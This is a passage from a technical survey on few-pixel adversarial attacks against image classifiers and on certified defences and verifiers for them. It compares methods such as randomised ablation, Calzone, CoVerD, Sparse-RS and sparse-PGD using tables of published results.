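Some applications return several likely labels, and the correct one only has to be among them. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended randomised ablation to this case. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker must lift three rivals above it. Each affected copy still has only one vote, so the rivals have to share the votes that the attacker gains. The correct label therefore stays in the top three if

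p − Δ > (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + Δ)/3,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of its three strongest rivals. The full theorem also allows similar tests with only the weakest one or two of these rivals, and the label is safe if it passes any of them.

Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.5 and the next three labels have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The correct label stays first if Δ is below 0.15 and in the top three if Δ is below about 0.29. For a CIFAR-10 image with 50 visible pixels, this certifies that the label stays first when up to three pixels change and in the top three when up to six change.

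Jia and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset, with 100,000 copies each. The table gives the share of images with a certificate for the correct label when the attacker may change five pixels:

| Dataset | First place, estimates by Levine and Feizi's method | First place, improved estimates | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 63.6% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | 58.6% | 60.8% | 69.2% |

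The small gain for first place comes from estimating the probabilities of all labels together. Levine and Feizi's method instead assumes that all votes not certain to belong to the top class might go to a single rival. Jia and colleagues also derived a slightly sharper formula, but it made almost no difference in these tests.

The certificate for first place is provably the best possible without further information about the base classifier. For any larger number of changed pixels than the certificate covers, there is a base classifier with the same vote probabilities for which the label would lose or tie for first place. For several labels, the certificate is at most one pixel below the best possible.

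### Dividing the pixels among networks

Randomised ablation needs so many copies because each pixel appears in a random selection of them. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* describes a version without randomness, in which each pixel appears in exactly one copy, so changing a pixel can alter only one vote. With 100 copies, certifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.13 seconds on one graphics processor, but the certificates were somewhat weaker, particularly on ImageNet.

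Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, train a separate small network for each group of pixels, a method they call feature partition aggregation. Suppose 41 of 60 networks vote for "three" and 12 for "eight". Each changed pixel can move at most one vote from "three" to "eight". Even if 14 changes each move a vote, "three" still leads by 27 to 26, so the certificate is 14 pixels. It holds with certainty because the method involves no sampling.

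The choice of pixel groups strongly affects how many images can be certified. With 60 groups on MNIST, each network receives only about 13 pixels, and 13 pixels from a corner would contain very little information about the digit. Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each group evenly over the image, which raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for a given budget by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups.

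They also use a run-off election so that votes for weaker classes still count. Suppose that "three" has 30 votes, "eight" has 20 and "five" has 10. The gap of 10 votes certifies the prediction against changes to five pixels. In the run-off, all 60 networks choose between "three" and "eight" according to which of the two they score higher. If nine of the ten networks that voted for "five" score "three" higher, "three" wins by 39 to 21, and an attacker would have to change ten votes to make "eight" win this round. The full certificate also checks whether "three" could drop out of the first two places or lose a run-off against another class.

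Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the run-off method with Jia and colleagues' version of randomised ablation, choosing the settings that gave each the highest median certificate:

| Dataset | Method | Median certificate | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Randomised ablation | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 0.68 s |
| MNIST | 60 pixel groups | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 0.003 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomised ablation | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 5.4 s |
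| CIFAR-10 | 115 pixel groups | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 0.007 s |

The larger certificates in the table come with lower accuracy, but the method is also more accurate when both methods have a median certificate of 10 pixels, reaching 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10. With the numbers of groups in the table, training on a single machine took about ten times as long as for randomised ablation, although separate machines could train the networks in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test the method on full ImageNet, and they note that related defences also avoid it because of the computation needed for training.

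Training the networks separately also protects against tampering with the training data. If an attacker controls one pixel position in every training image, only the network that uses that position is affected. The certificate therefore holds as long as the attacker alters no more than a certain total number of positions in the training images, the test image or both.

A certificate for scattered pixels also covers patches. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of images against changes to any 24 pixels. Derandomised smoothing, a specialised patch defence, certified between 0% and 72.7% against rectangular patches of 24 pixels, depending on the patch's shape. Some later work applies masking and voting to patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers predictions with several labels. *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% accuracy on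 unaltered images and 75.5% robust accuracy against patches that cover 2% of the image, and *MRCert* (2026) certifies images that already contain a patch. These patch results do not apply to attacks that scatter pixels over the image.

### Classifying by the nearest box

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) propose Box-NN, a certifiable classifier that does not use votes. It stores a set of labelled boxes, each of which gives an interval for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their intervals, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

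Changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most 1, so it changes the difference between the distances to two boxes by at most 2. If the nearest box is 20 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 51 pixels away, the attacker must change at least 16 pixels to alter the prediction, so the certificate is 15 pixels. Computing it only requires comparing distances.

Box-NN had a median certificate of 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for feature partition aggregation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, it reached 22 pixels, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. But for small budgets, some of the voting classifiers certified more images. Pal and colleagues also found the boxes difficult to train on more complex images. Box-NN replaces the neural network entirely, so it cannot be used to check an existing one.

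*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also classifies by vote, but adds noise only to randomly selected pixels. It is designed for attackers who can alter only part of an image.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

All of these certificates apply to a new classifier, not to a network already in use. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, notes that randomised smoothing turns the original model into a smoothed classifier and that the guarantee applies only to the smoothed one. If an operator certifies the vote but runs the base network only once per image to save time, the certificate does not apply. A network that the one-pixel attack can fool also stays just as vulnerable if someone trains a voting classifier on the same data.

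Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10, randomised ablation lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 93.0% to 78.3% and guarantees at least 50% accuracy when an attacker changes up to seven pixels. Suppose attacks always fool the ordinary network and the vote achieves only its guaranteed 50%. The vote then classifies more images correctly overall only if more than about 23% of images are attacked. At lower attack rates, an operator may still prefer the vote if errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones.

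Verifying the original network avoids this loss of accuracy, but it covers attacks on fewer pixels. The verifier of Deng and colleagues, for example, handles changes to about five pixels on small images, while randomised ablation certifies a median of 16 on ImageNet. A vote certificate can also be computed from the votes alone, so it works for a base classifier of any size or design.

The certificate uses only the votes, so it must assume that every copy with a changed pixel gets the vote the attacker wants. Real networks often still classify such copies correctly. This may explain part of the gap on MNIST between the median certificate of 8 pixels and the 31 pixels that the Pointwise attack needed, though a stronger attack might also need fewer than 31. Jia and colleagues' proof implies that a better analysis of the same vote probabilities cannot close the gap. Larger certificates would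 require information about the base classifier or a different way of dividing the pixels.

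## Covering all small pixel sets with fewer large ones, 2023 to 2024

An MNIST image has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check one at a time. In 2023, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published Calzone, a sound and complete verifier for existing networks that avoids checking each set separately. In 2024, Shapira and colleagues introduced CoVerD, a faster successor.

### Large sets that contain the small ones

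Calzone relies on the fact that if no change to a set of pixels alters the prediction, then no change to a subset does either, because the attacker may leave the other pixels as they are. One proof for 20 pixels therefore covers all 15,504 sets of five pixels among them. An ordinary box verifier can attempt this proof, since the possible values of the 20 pixels form a box.

Every set of t pixels must lie inside at least one of the large sets. A family of k-pixel sets with this property is called a covering design, and its sets are called blocks.

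For example, suppose that an image has seven pixels and the attacker may change two of them. There are 21 pairs of pixels, and these seven triples cover them all:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

If the box verifier proves the prediction safe on all seven triples, the network is robust to every two-pixel change, and the verifier has run seven times instead of 21.

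### How small a covering can be

Each triple contains three pairs, so covering 21 pairs takes at least seven triples, and the covering above is as small as possible. The same count works for any image. With v pixels, a covering needs at least

C(v, t)/C(k, t)

blocks. The covering reaches this bound only if no set of t pixels lies in two blocks, which is often impossible.

Schönheim proved a tighter bound in 1964. Take one pixel and consider only the blocks that contain it. Without that pixel, these blocks must cover every set of t − 1 pixels among the other v − 1, which gives a minimum number of blocks for each pixel. Adding this minimum over all v pixels counts each block k times, so the total must be divided by k and rounded up. Applying the argument repeatedly gives

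⌈v/k ⌈(v − 1)/(k − 1) ⌈… ⌈(v − t + 1)/(k − t + 1)⌉ …⌉⌉⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With eight pixels, for instance, there are 28 pairs, and the simple count requires ten triples. But each pixel has to meet seven others, two at a time, so it must appear in four triples. Eight pixels with four appearances each make 32 appearances, and with three per triple this takes at least 11 triples.

The table below gives the bounds for five changed pixels in an MNIST image. The last column shows how long a verifier would take, at a thousand sets per second, to check as many sets as Schönheim's bound gives.

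| Pixels per set (k) | Counting bound | Schönheim's bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 77 years |
| 10 | 9.67 billion | 9.67 billion | 112 days |
| 20 | 157.2 million | 158.1 million | 44 hours |
| 40 | 3.70 million | 3.77 million | 63 minutes |
| 80 | 101,372 | 109,084 | 1.8 minutes |

Larger sets also slow the growth in the number of sets needed as the pixel budget rises. Raising the budget from t to t + 1 multiplies the counting bound by (v − t)/(k − t). From four pixels to five, this factor is 780 for sets of five pixels but about 10 for sets of 80. A verifier that checks every smallest set has 156 times as many sets to check at five pixels as at four, so the extra pixel adds much less work for a verifier that can prove sets of 80 pixels.

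Both bounds are only minimums, and real coverings can be far larger. One simple method divides the 784 pixels into 49 groups of 16 and takes every combination of five groups. Any five pixels lie in at most five groups, so these combinations cover every set of five pixels. Each combination has 80 pixels, but there are 1.9 million of them, 17 times Schönheim's bound.

### From a covering to a proof

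Calzone combines the covering with a box verifier and a MILP solver. For each image, it goes through these steps:

1. It draws random sets of pixels of different sizes and runs the box verifier on each. This gives an estimate of how often the verifier proves a set of each size and how long it takes.
2. It uses these estimates to choose the size of the first sets and the sizes to use when a set fails.
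3. It covers the image with sets of the chosen size and runs the box verifier on each.
4. If the verifier fails on a set, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and checks them in the same way.
5. If a set has only t pixels left and still fails, Calzone hands it to the MILP solver, which either proves the prediction safe or finds an altered image that changes it.

In the seven-pixel example, suppose the verifier proves every triple except {2, 5, 7}. Calzone splits this triple into {2, 5}, {2, 7} and {5, 7}. If the verifier then fails only on {5, 7}, the MILP solver decides that pair. The whole proof takes ten runs of the box verifier and one of the solver.

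A failed set can be split into smaller sets that still have more than t pixels. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the three triples {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs in {1, 3, 7, 8}.

When Calzone reports an image as robust, every set of t pixels lies inside a set that the box verifier or the MILP solver has proved safe. The sets shrink with every split, so the process must end, and the solver can settle any set of t pixels that the box verifier could not. As with other complete verifiers, a time limit may stop Calzone before it finishes.

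### Why larger sets fail more often

The box verifier cannot prove robustness for every large set, because the box for k pixels contains images in which all k have changed, although the attacker may change only t. If it could, the best plan would be to use the largest sets.

If a linear classifier has a margin of 3 and each pixel can lower it by at most 0.1, changing five pixels lowers it by at most 0.5, so the prediction is safe. The box verifier can also prove the prediction safe for any set of up to 29 pixels. It fails for a set of 40 because changing all of them could lower the margin by 4. Even an exact verifier would fail on this box, as on the box for the whole image, because it contains misclassified images with more than five changed pixels.

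For neural networks, verification also fails because of loose bounds. Letting more pixels vary makes more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the bounds, so the verifier may fail to certify a box even when every image in it keeps its label.

Each failure requires more checks. In the seven-pixel example, splitting a failed triple adds three. With four failed triples, the total is 7 + 12 = 19 checks, still fewer than the 21 needed to check every pair. With five, the total is 22, and starting with pairs would have been faster.

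This example covers every set of five pixels in an MNIST image, assuming that coverings of the size given by Schönheim's bound exist and that every check takes equally long. The first stage checks 109,084 sets of 80 pixels, and each set that fails is split into at least 62 sets of 40. If 70% of the large sets pass, the two stages take 2.1 million checks in total, compared with 3.8 million when starting with sets of 40. If only 30% pass, the two stages take 4.8 million. Starting with sets of 80 saves work here only if at least 46% of them pass.

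### Choosing the sizes

Calzone chooses the sizes before it starts the proof. Deng and colleagues describe its method as dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller ones and reusing their results. In its simplest form, the expected time to settle a set of k pixels is

T(k) = c(k) + (1 − p(k)) × N(k, j) × T(j).

Here c(k) is the average time for one check, p(k) is the share of sets of k pixels that pass, and N(k, j) is the number of sets of j pixels needed to cover a set of k. The program starts with sets of t pixels, where a failed check adds the time for a MILP. For each larger size k, it tries every smaller size j for the split and keeps the fastest. Finally, it multiplies each T(k) by the number of sets needed to cover the whole image and chooses the size with the lowest total.

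This plan can use an unusual mixture of set sizes. For instance, if almost all sets of 40 pass but sets of 50 often fail, it can split every failed set of 80 directly into sets of 40. The best size also depends on the image, because a digit that the network recognises with a large margin can tolerate larger boxes than one close to the decision boundary.

The success rates p(k) and times c(k) don't depend on the pixel budget, because the box for a given set of k pixels is the same whether the attacker may change three of them or five. A larger budget still changes the plan, because each covering then needs more sets.

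The formula treats the smaller sets as if they were random, but sets inside a failed set are more likely to fail. Suppose 30% of sets of 80 and 0.1% of sets of 40 fail, and a set of 80 always fails if it contains a failing set of 40. Then 0.1/30, or about 0.33%, of the sets of 40 inside failed sets of 80 fail, more than three times the overall rate. A plan based on the overall rate would underestimate the work that remains after the first failures.

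The sample also limits how well Calzone can estimate rare failures. If 500 random sets of one size all pass, the failure rate could still be 0.6% by the formula for random samples, or about 23,000 failures among 3.8 million sets. Such an error can make the plan slow but cannot make the proof wrong, because Calzone later checks every set in the covering. This is the main difference from the methods in the section on grids and random samples, where the conclusions depend on the sample.

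### Coverings with blocks of unequal size

Calzone covers the image with sets of pixels of one fixed size. No general method finds the smallest such covering, but mathematicians know efficient constructions for certain numbers of pixels and set sizes. CoVerD adapts these constructions to images with other numbers of pixels, but the resulting sets vary in size.

The covering of seven pixels comes from such a construction. Written in binary, the pixel numbers 1 to 7 are 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Pixels 2, 4 and 6 form a block because their last digit is 0. Pixels 1, 6 and 7 form another because their first two digits add up to an even number. Each of the seven blocks contains the pixels for which a particular digit, or the sum of particular digits, is even.

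For a budget of t, the construction gives each pixel a label of t + 1 whole numbers between 0 and q − 1, where q is a prime number. No label may be a multiple of another, and all sums are taken modulo q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. A block contains every pixel whose label satisfies an equation of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₜ₊₁xₜ₊₁ = 0,

where the coefficients a are not all zero. Any t pixels share a block. To find it, one has to choose t + 1 coefficients that satisfy t equations, one for each pixel, and a system with more unknowns than equations of this kind always has a solution other than zero.

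The construction fixes the number of labels. For t = 5 and q = 11, there are 177,156 labels and the same number of blocks, each with 16,105 labels. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so CoVerD can choose 784 labels, assign one to each pixel, and remove the rest from every block. Every set of five pixels still lies in a block, but some blocks now have more pixels than others.

The effect is easy to see when the seven-pixel image loses pixels 6 and 7. The blocks become

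{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}.

The block {1} contains no pair, so the verifier can skip it. The other six blocks cover all ten pairs among the five remaining pixels. Making the blocks the same size again would mean filling up the small ones, which would make some boxes harder to prove, or splitting the large ones, which would add checks. CoVerD instead runs the box verifier on the blocks as they are. Shapira and colleagues call such a covering a covering verification design.

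### Choosing a covering without building it

Different values of q give different coverings, and CoVerD has to choose among them. Building each candidate takes a lot of time and memory. For q = 11, writing out the blocks before removing any labels would take 2.9 billion entries. Shapira and colleagues therefore proved formulas for the mean and variance of the block sizes that let CoVerD compare coverings before building them.

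Suppose that the original construction has v′ labels and blocks of size k′, and that the image has v pixels. On average, a block keeps a share v/v′ of its labels, so the mean size is

μ = vk′/v′.

Every pair of labels appears in the same number of blocks, which also determines the variance:

σ² = μ(1 + (v − 1)(k′ − 1)/(v′ − 1) − μ).

In the small example, v = 5, v′ = 7 and k′ = 3. The mean is 15/7, or about 2.14, and the variance is about 0.41. Both match the seven blocks listed above.

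For five changed pixels in an MNIST image, the formulas give these values for four candidates:

| q | Number of blocks | Mean block size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19,608 | 112.0 | 9.6 |
| 11 | 177,156 | 71.3 | 8.0 |
| 13 | 402,234 | 60.3 | 7.5 |
| 17 | 1,508,598 | 46.1 | 6.6 |

These coverings are much smaller than those from the simple grouping method. Dividing the image into 56 groups of 14 pixels and taking every combination of five groups gives 3.8 million sets of 70 pixels, about 22 times as many as the construction with q = 11.

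CoVerD uses the mean and variance to predict how many blocks of each size a candidate has. It combines these counts with the estimated time per block of each size, including the time for splitting failed blocks, and chooses the candidate with the lowest estimated total time. In the table, the covering with q = 13 has 2.3 times as many blocks as the one with q = 11, so it is faster only if its blocks take less than 1/2.3 as long on average.

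The mean block size alone would not be enough for this comparison. Suppose half of the blocks have 63 pixels and take 1 millisecond each, while the other half have 79 pixels and take 9 milliseconds each because they often fail. The average time is 5 milliseconds, but a block of the mean size, 71 pixels, might take only 2, so a prediction based on the mean size would be far too low.

After choosing a covering, CoVerD builds its blocks as it needs them instead of storing the whole covering. This keeps memory use low and lets several processors check different blocks at the same time. When a block fails verification, CoVerD splits it into smaller ones, as Calzone does. The initial covering depends partly on random choices, so running time can vary between runs on the same image.

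### Results for Calzone

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen tested Calzone on several datasets and networks against attacks that change up to five pixels. Most proofs took a few minutes, but the hardest, such as those for five pixels, took a few hours.

They also compared Calzone with a verifier based on a MILP, which already failed to scale at three pixels. A single MILP can represent the whole few-pixel ball by giving each pixel i a switch bᵢ that is either 0 or 1:

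xᵢ(1 − bᵢ) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + bᵢ(1 − xᵢ),  b₁ + b₂ + … + bᵥ ≤ t.

If bᵢ is 0, the pixel keeps its value xᵢ. If bᵢ is 1, the new value x′ᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This adds 784 binary variables for an MNIST image. It also leaves many ReLUs unstable, because any pixel could change. When Calzone calls a MILP solver, only t known pixels can change, so far fewer ReLUs need a binary variable.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later used Calzone to find exactly how many of the first 100 test images withstand any one-pixel change for each of eight networks. The table also lists neuron counts from Deng and colleagues. PGD training means adversarial training with projected gradient descent.

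| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Correctly classified | Robust to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, PGD training | 1,000 | 99 | 97 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 3,604 | 98 | 95 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD training | 3,604 | 94 | 93 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD training | 4,504 | 99 | 94 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 34,688 | 97 | 94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, PGD training | 3,604 | 83 | 75 |
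| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, PGD training | 4,504 | 86 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, PGD training | 4,852 | 70 | 61 |

On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel attack exists for exactly nine of the 70 correctly classified images. Calzone can establish this without testing all 17 billion one-pixel changes to each image, because the box verifier covers every possible colour of a pixel at once. Using one box per pixel would require only 1,024 boxes per image. When the budget is one pixel, a covering is a division of the image into groups of pixels, which can reduce the number of boxes further.

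These networks are small by current standards, and each was tested on only 100 images. As in the L0-TRE tests, accuracy did not reliably indicate robustness. On MNIST, the medium convolutional network and the fully connected network both classified 99 images correctly, but five images were vulnerable to a one-pixel change on the convolutional network, compared with two on the fully connected one.

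### Results for CoVerD

CoVerD cut average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with Calzone, and Shapira and colleagues report that it can also handle larger pixel budgets. The speed-up is useful but small compared with the growth in the number of sets. Even with blocks of 80 pixels, the minimum number of blocks grows about tenfold when the number of changed pixels rises from four to five.

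Each image had a time limit of five hours on eight graphics processors, so one image could take up to 40 processor-hours. CoVerD may call its box verifier, GPUPoly, about a million times for one image. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen reran CoVerD on its hardest tests, with three random seeds for each image, some proofs still took hours and some runs reached the time limit.

The largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network were harder to verify. Deng and colleagues report that tests of Calzone and CoVerD on these networks stopped at three pixels. Their own verifier had to rely heavily on MILPs with three pixels because the bounds for these networks are loose. On CIFAR-10, the boxes are also larger because each free pixel adds three values.

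With less computation, CoVerD settles far fewer images. Deng and colleagues tested it with a budget of five pixels on 100 images for each of eleven MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, using four graphics processors. The half-hour limit and the initial attack were the same as in their tests of FocusBranch. Their counts give these averages:

| Type of network | Number of networks | Attack bound | Verified share with CoVerD |
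|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 | 70% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional | 5 | 64% | 20% |

Deng and colleagues, who developed a competing verifier, tested CoVerD on images that had survived the attacks. It proved robustness for only one of 421 images on the fully connected networks and 99 of 319 on the convolutional networks. These results show how much CoVerD depends on computation time and the type of network, but not what it can prove in five hours, because the tests used a tenth of the original time limit.

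One likely reason for the difference is that in a fully connected network, every pixel feeds every first-layer neuron, so each additional free pixel widens the range of values each of those neurons can take. In a convolutional network, a pixel feeds only the first-layer neurons that cover its part of the image. When the free pixels are scattered, many of the first-layer neurons receive only one or two of them, so larger sets can be verified.

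Deng and colleagues explain that covering methods work well when the verifier can prove robustness on large pixel sets, because a few of these cover all the small ones. CoVerD's box verifier makes such proofs harder than necessary by allowing every pixel in a set to change at once, although the attacker may change only t of them.

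## Stronger attacks and the estimates they lowered, 2020 to 2026

The largest network in the verification tests described above has 34,688 neurons. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, one of the smaller networks in current attack research, has more than half a million ReLUs. For networks of this size, researchers can usually report only an attack bound, which depends on the attack used.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, ran old and new attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels. The network had adversarial training against small changes to every pixel and was 87.4% accurate on unaltered images. The table gives the share of test images that it still classified correctly under each attack:

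| Attack | Published | Images left unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 2018 | 52.6% |
| CornerSearch | 2019 | 26.7% |
| PGD0 | 2019 | 25.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | 2024 | 9.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 2020 | 6.1% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack (sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS together) | 2024 | 5.3% |

SparseFool is at a disadvantage here because it does not use a fixed pixel budget. PGD0 does use one, but it still left almost five times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack did.

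### Random swaps that must lower the margin

Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that always uses its full budget of k pixels. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random corner of the colour cube. It then repeats three steps:

1. It restores some of the changed pixels to their original colours and changes the same number of other pixels, again chosen at random and set to random corners.
2. It runs the network on the new image.
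3. It keeps the swap if the margin has fallen and undoes it otherwise.

The search stops when the network misclassifies the image or after a fixed number of queries, often 10,000. The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With a budget of 20 pixels, it might swap six at first and only one near the end.

A calculation in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that undoing the bad swaps makes this blind search efficient. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image help the attacker, that each lowers the margin equally, and that the attack succeeds once its set of 20 pixels contains ten of them. When the set contains no helpful pixels, swapping one pixel adds a helpful one with probability 50/1,004, so the first improvement takes about 20 tries. When the set contains nine, the swap must also avoid removing one of them, so it succeeds with probability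 (11/20)(41/1,004), or 2.2%, and the last improvement takes about 45 tries. All ten improvements together take about 300 tries. A search that kept every swap would in effect test random sets of 20 pixels, and at most one in 70 million of those contains ten helpful pixels.

Sparse-RS needed far fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks and also beat white-box ones. *Sparse-RS* reports that the attack failed on 4.2% of images when it could change 50 pixels per image against an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 18.8% for PGD0. CornerSearch failed on 28% of a smaller sample of 100 images, although it could use 600,000 queries per image instead of 10,000. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network on every image the network had classified correctly, and it needed 25 queries or fewer for half of them.

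Sparse-RS also lowered the estimates for two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, that had seemed unusually robust. These classifiers run an optimisation through a generative model for each prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute, so their developers had tested them only with black-box attacks. When up to 12 pixels could be changed, ABS and Binary ABS still classified 69% and 77% of 100 test images correctly under the Pointwise attack, but only 45% and 49% under Sparse-RS. Levine and Feizi's median of 31 pixels for their voting classifier also came from the Pointwise attack.

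Sparse-RS compared less favorably with other attacks when the changed pixels had to form a patch. On the VGG network, it succeeded on 87.8% of images with a 20 by 20 patch, while a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3%.

### A smooth stand-in for the pixel count

σ-zero is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest number of changes instead of working to a budget. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and has no slope anywhere else. *σ-zero* therefore replaces the count with

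Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001),

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. An unchanged value adds 0 to the sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is close to the true count when all changes are either large or zero, and it has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

The attack minimises the margin plus this sum divided by the number of values in the image. Once the network misclassifies the image, the margin no longer counts, and the attack minimises only the sum, which makes the change sparser. Gradient descent tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it while the prediction is correct. After 1,000 steps, it returns the misclassified image with the fewest changed values.

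On one robust CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values and took 0.73 seconds per image. The next best attack needed 16 values and 4.7 seconds. But σ-zero looks weaker when the budget limits pixels instead of values. Changing one value in each of 25 pixels exceeds a 20-pixel budget, although that budget would allow an attacker to change all 60 values in 20 pixels. This may partly explain σ-zero's weak results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, where it left 19% to 37% of images unbroken on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 5% to 14% for sparse-AutoAttack. With a budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet, it came within about three percentage points of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it on four of five networks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses another smooth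 count that can treat the three channels of a pixel as one unit.

### Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-PGD is a white-box attack that changes at most a fixed number k of pixels. It gives every pixel a score and, separately, a proposed colour change, then applies the changes at the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step it computes the gradient, raises the scores of pixels that seem useful and moves the proposed colours in the direction that increases the network's error. If the same k pixels keep the highest scores for three steps without the attack succeeding, it replaces all the scores with random ones.

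Zhong and Liu use two versions of the colour update. The projected version updates only the colours of the k chosen pixels, which refines the current attack. The unprojected version updates every pixel's colour, so a pixel chosen later already has a promising colour. Neither version is better on every network. Both versions can also restrict the changes to whole rows, columns or patches by scoring these shapes instead of single pixels.

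Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If a run of the network counts as one unit of work and a gradient computation as two more, each step takes three units in either version of sparse-PGD and one in Sparse-RS. An image that no attack breaks therefore takes seven units per step across the three attacks.

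Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS differ most in how they handle a step that raises the margin. Sparse-RS undoes the step, whereas sparse-PGD continues from the new image and therefore depends on the gradient being right most of the time.

### Training against few-pixel attacks

The attack used in adversarial training has to be fast because it runs on every batch of images. Zhong and Liu use 20 steps of sparse-PGD, choosing one of its two versions at random for each batch. They call this method sAT. Their variant, sTRADES, also accounts for accuracy on unaltered images. They let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing, up to 120 in training for the networks below.

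The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels. PGD0 training comes in the same two variants:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD0 | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Against PGD0, TRADES variant | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
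| Against sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Against sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Training networks against PGD0 mostly taught them to withstand that particular search method. They still classified 56% and 61% of images correctly under PGD0, but less than 5% under sparse-AutoAttack. Zhong and Liu also tested ten networks trained against changes that were limited in size but could affect any number of pixels. All ten did better against sparse-AutoAttack than the networks trained against PGD0, classifying 4.9% to 16.9% of images correctly.

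Training against sparse-PGD produced a larger gain, which persisted under Sparse-RS, an attack not used in training. Under that attack, sTRADES still classified 61.8% of images correctly, far more than any of the other networks. But testing with sparse-PGD alone would have overstated accuracy under attack by about 20 percentage points for sTRADES and 39 for sAT.

This error grows with the pixel budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the sAT network at several budgets on 1,000 or 2,000 images:

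| Pixel budget | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% | 18.9 |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% | 30.0 |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 39.8 |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% | 52.5 |

When tested with sparse-PGD alone, the network appears to lose almost no accuracy as the attacker goes from five pixels to 30. This is suspicious, because 30 freely chosen pixels should do much more damage than five.

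The attack used in training becomes unreliable because a network can lower its training error without removing the changes that fool it. It can instead make its gradients point away from those changes, so that an attack that follows gradients misses them. This is called gradient masking. The problem is worse when training uses a single attack step to save time, because the network may learn to resist only that weak attack, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports this failure for few-pixel attacks and gives evidence that the error surface is more rugged under a limit on the number of changed pixels than under the usual limits on the size of a change.

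Sparse-PGD is sometimes a stronger test than Sparse-RS. XCiT-S12, an ImageNet transformer adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel, has more useful gradients. With 50 changed pixels, the projected version of sparse-PGD left 30.5% of its images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Evaluating every network with Sparse-RS alone would therefore overestimate the robustness of some.

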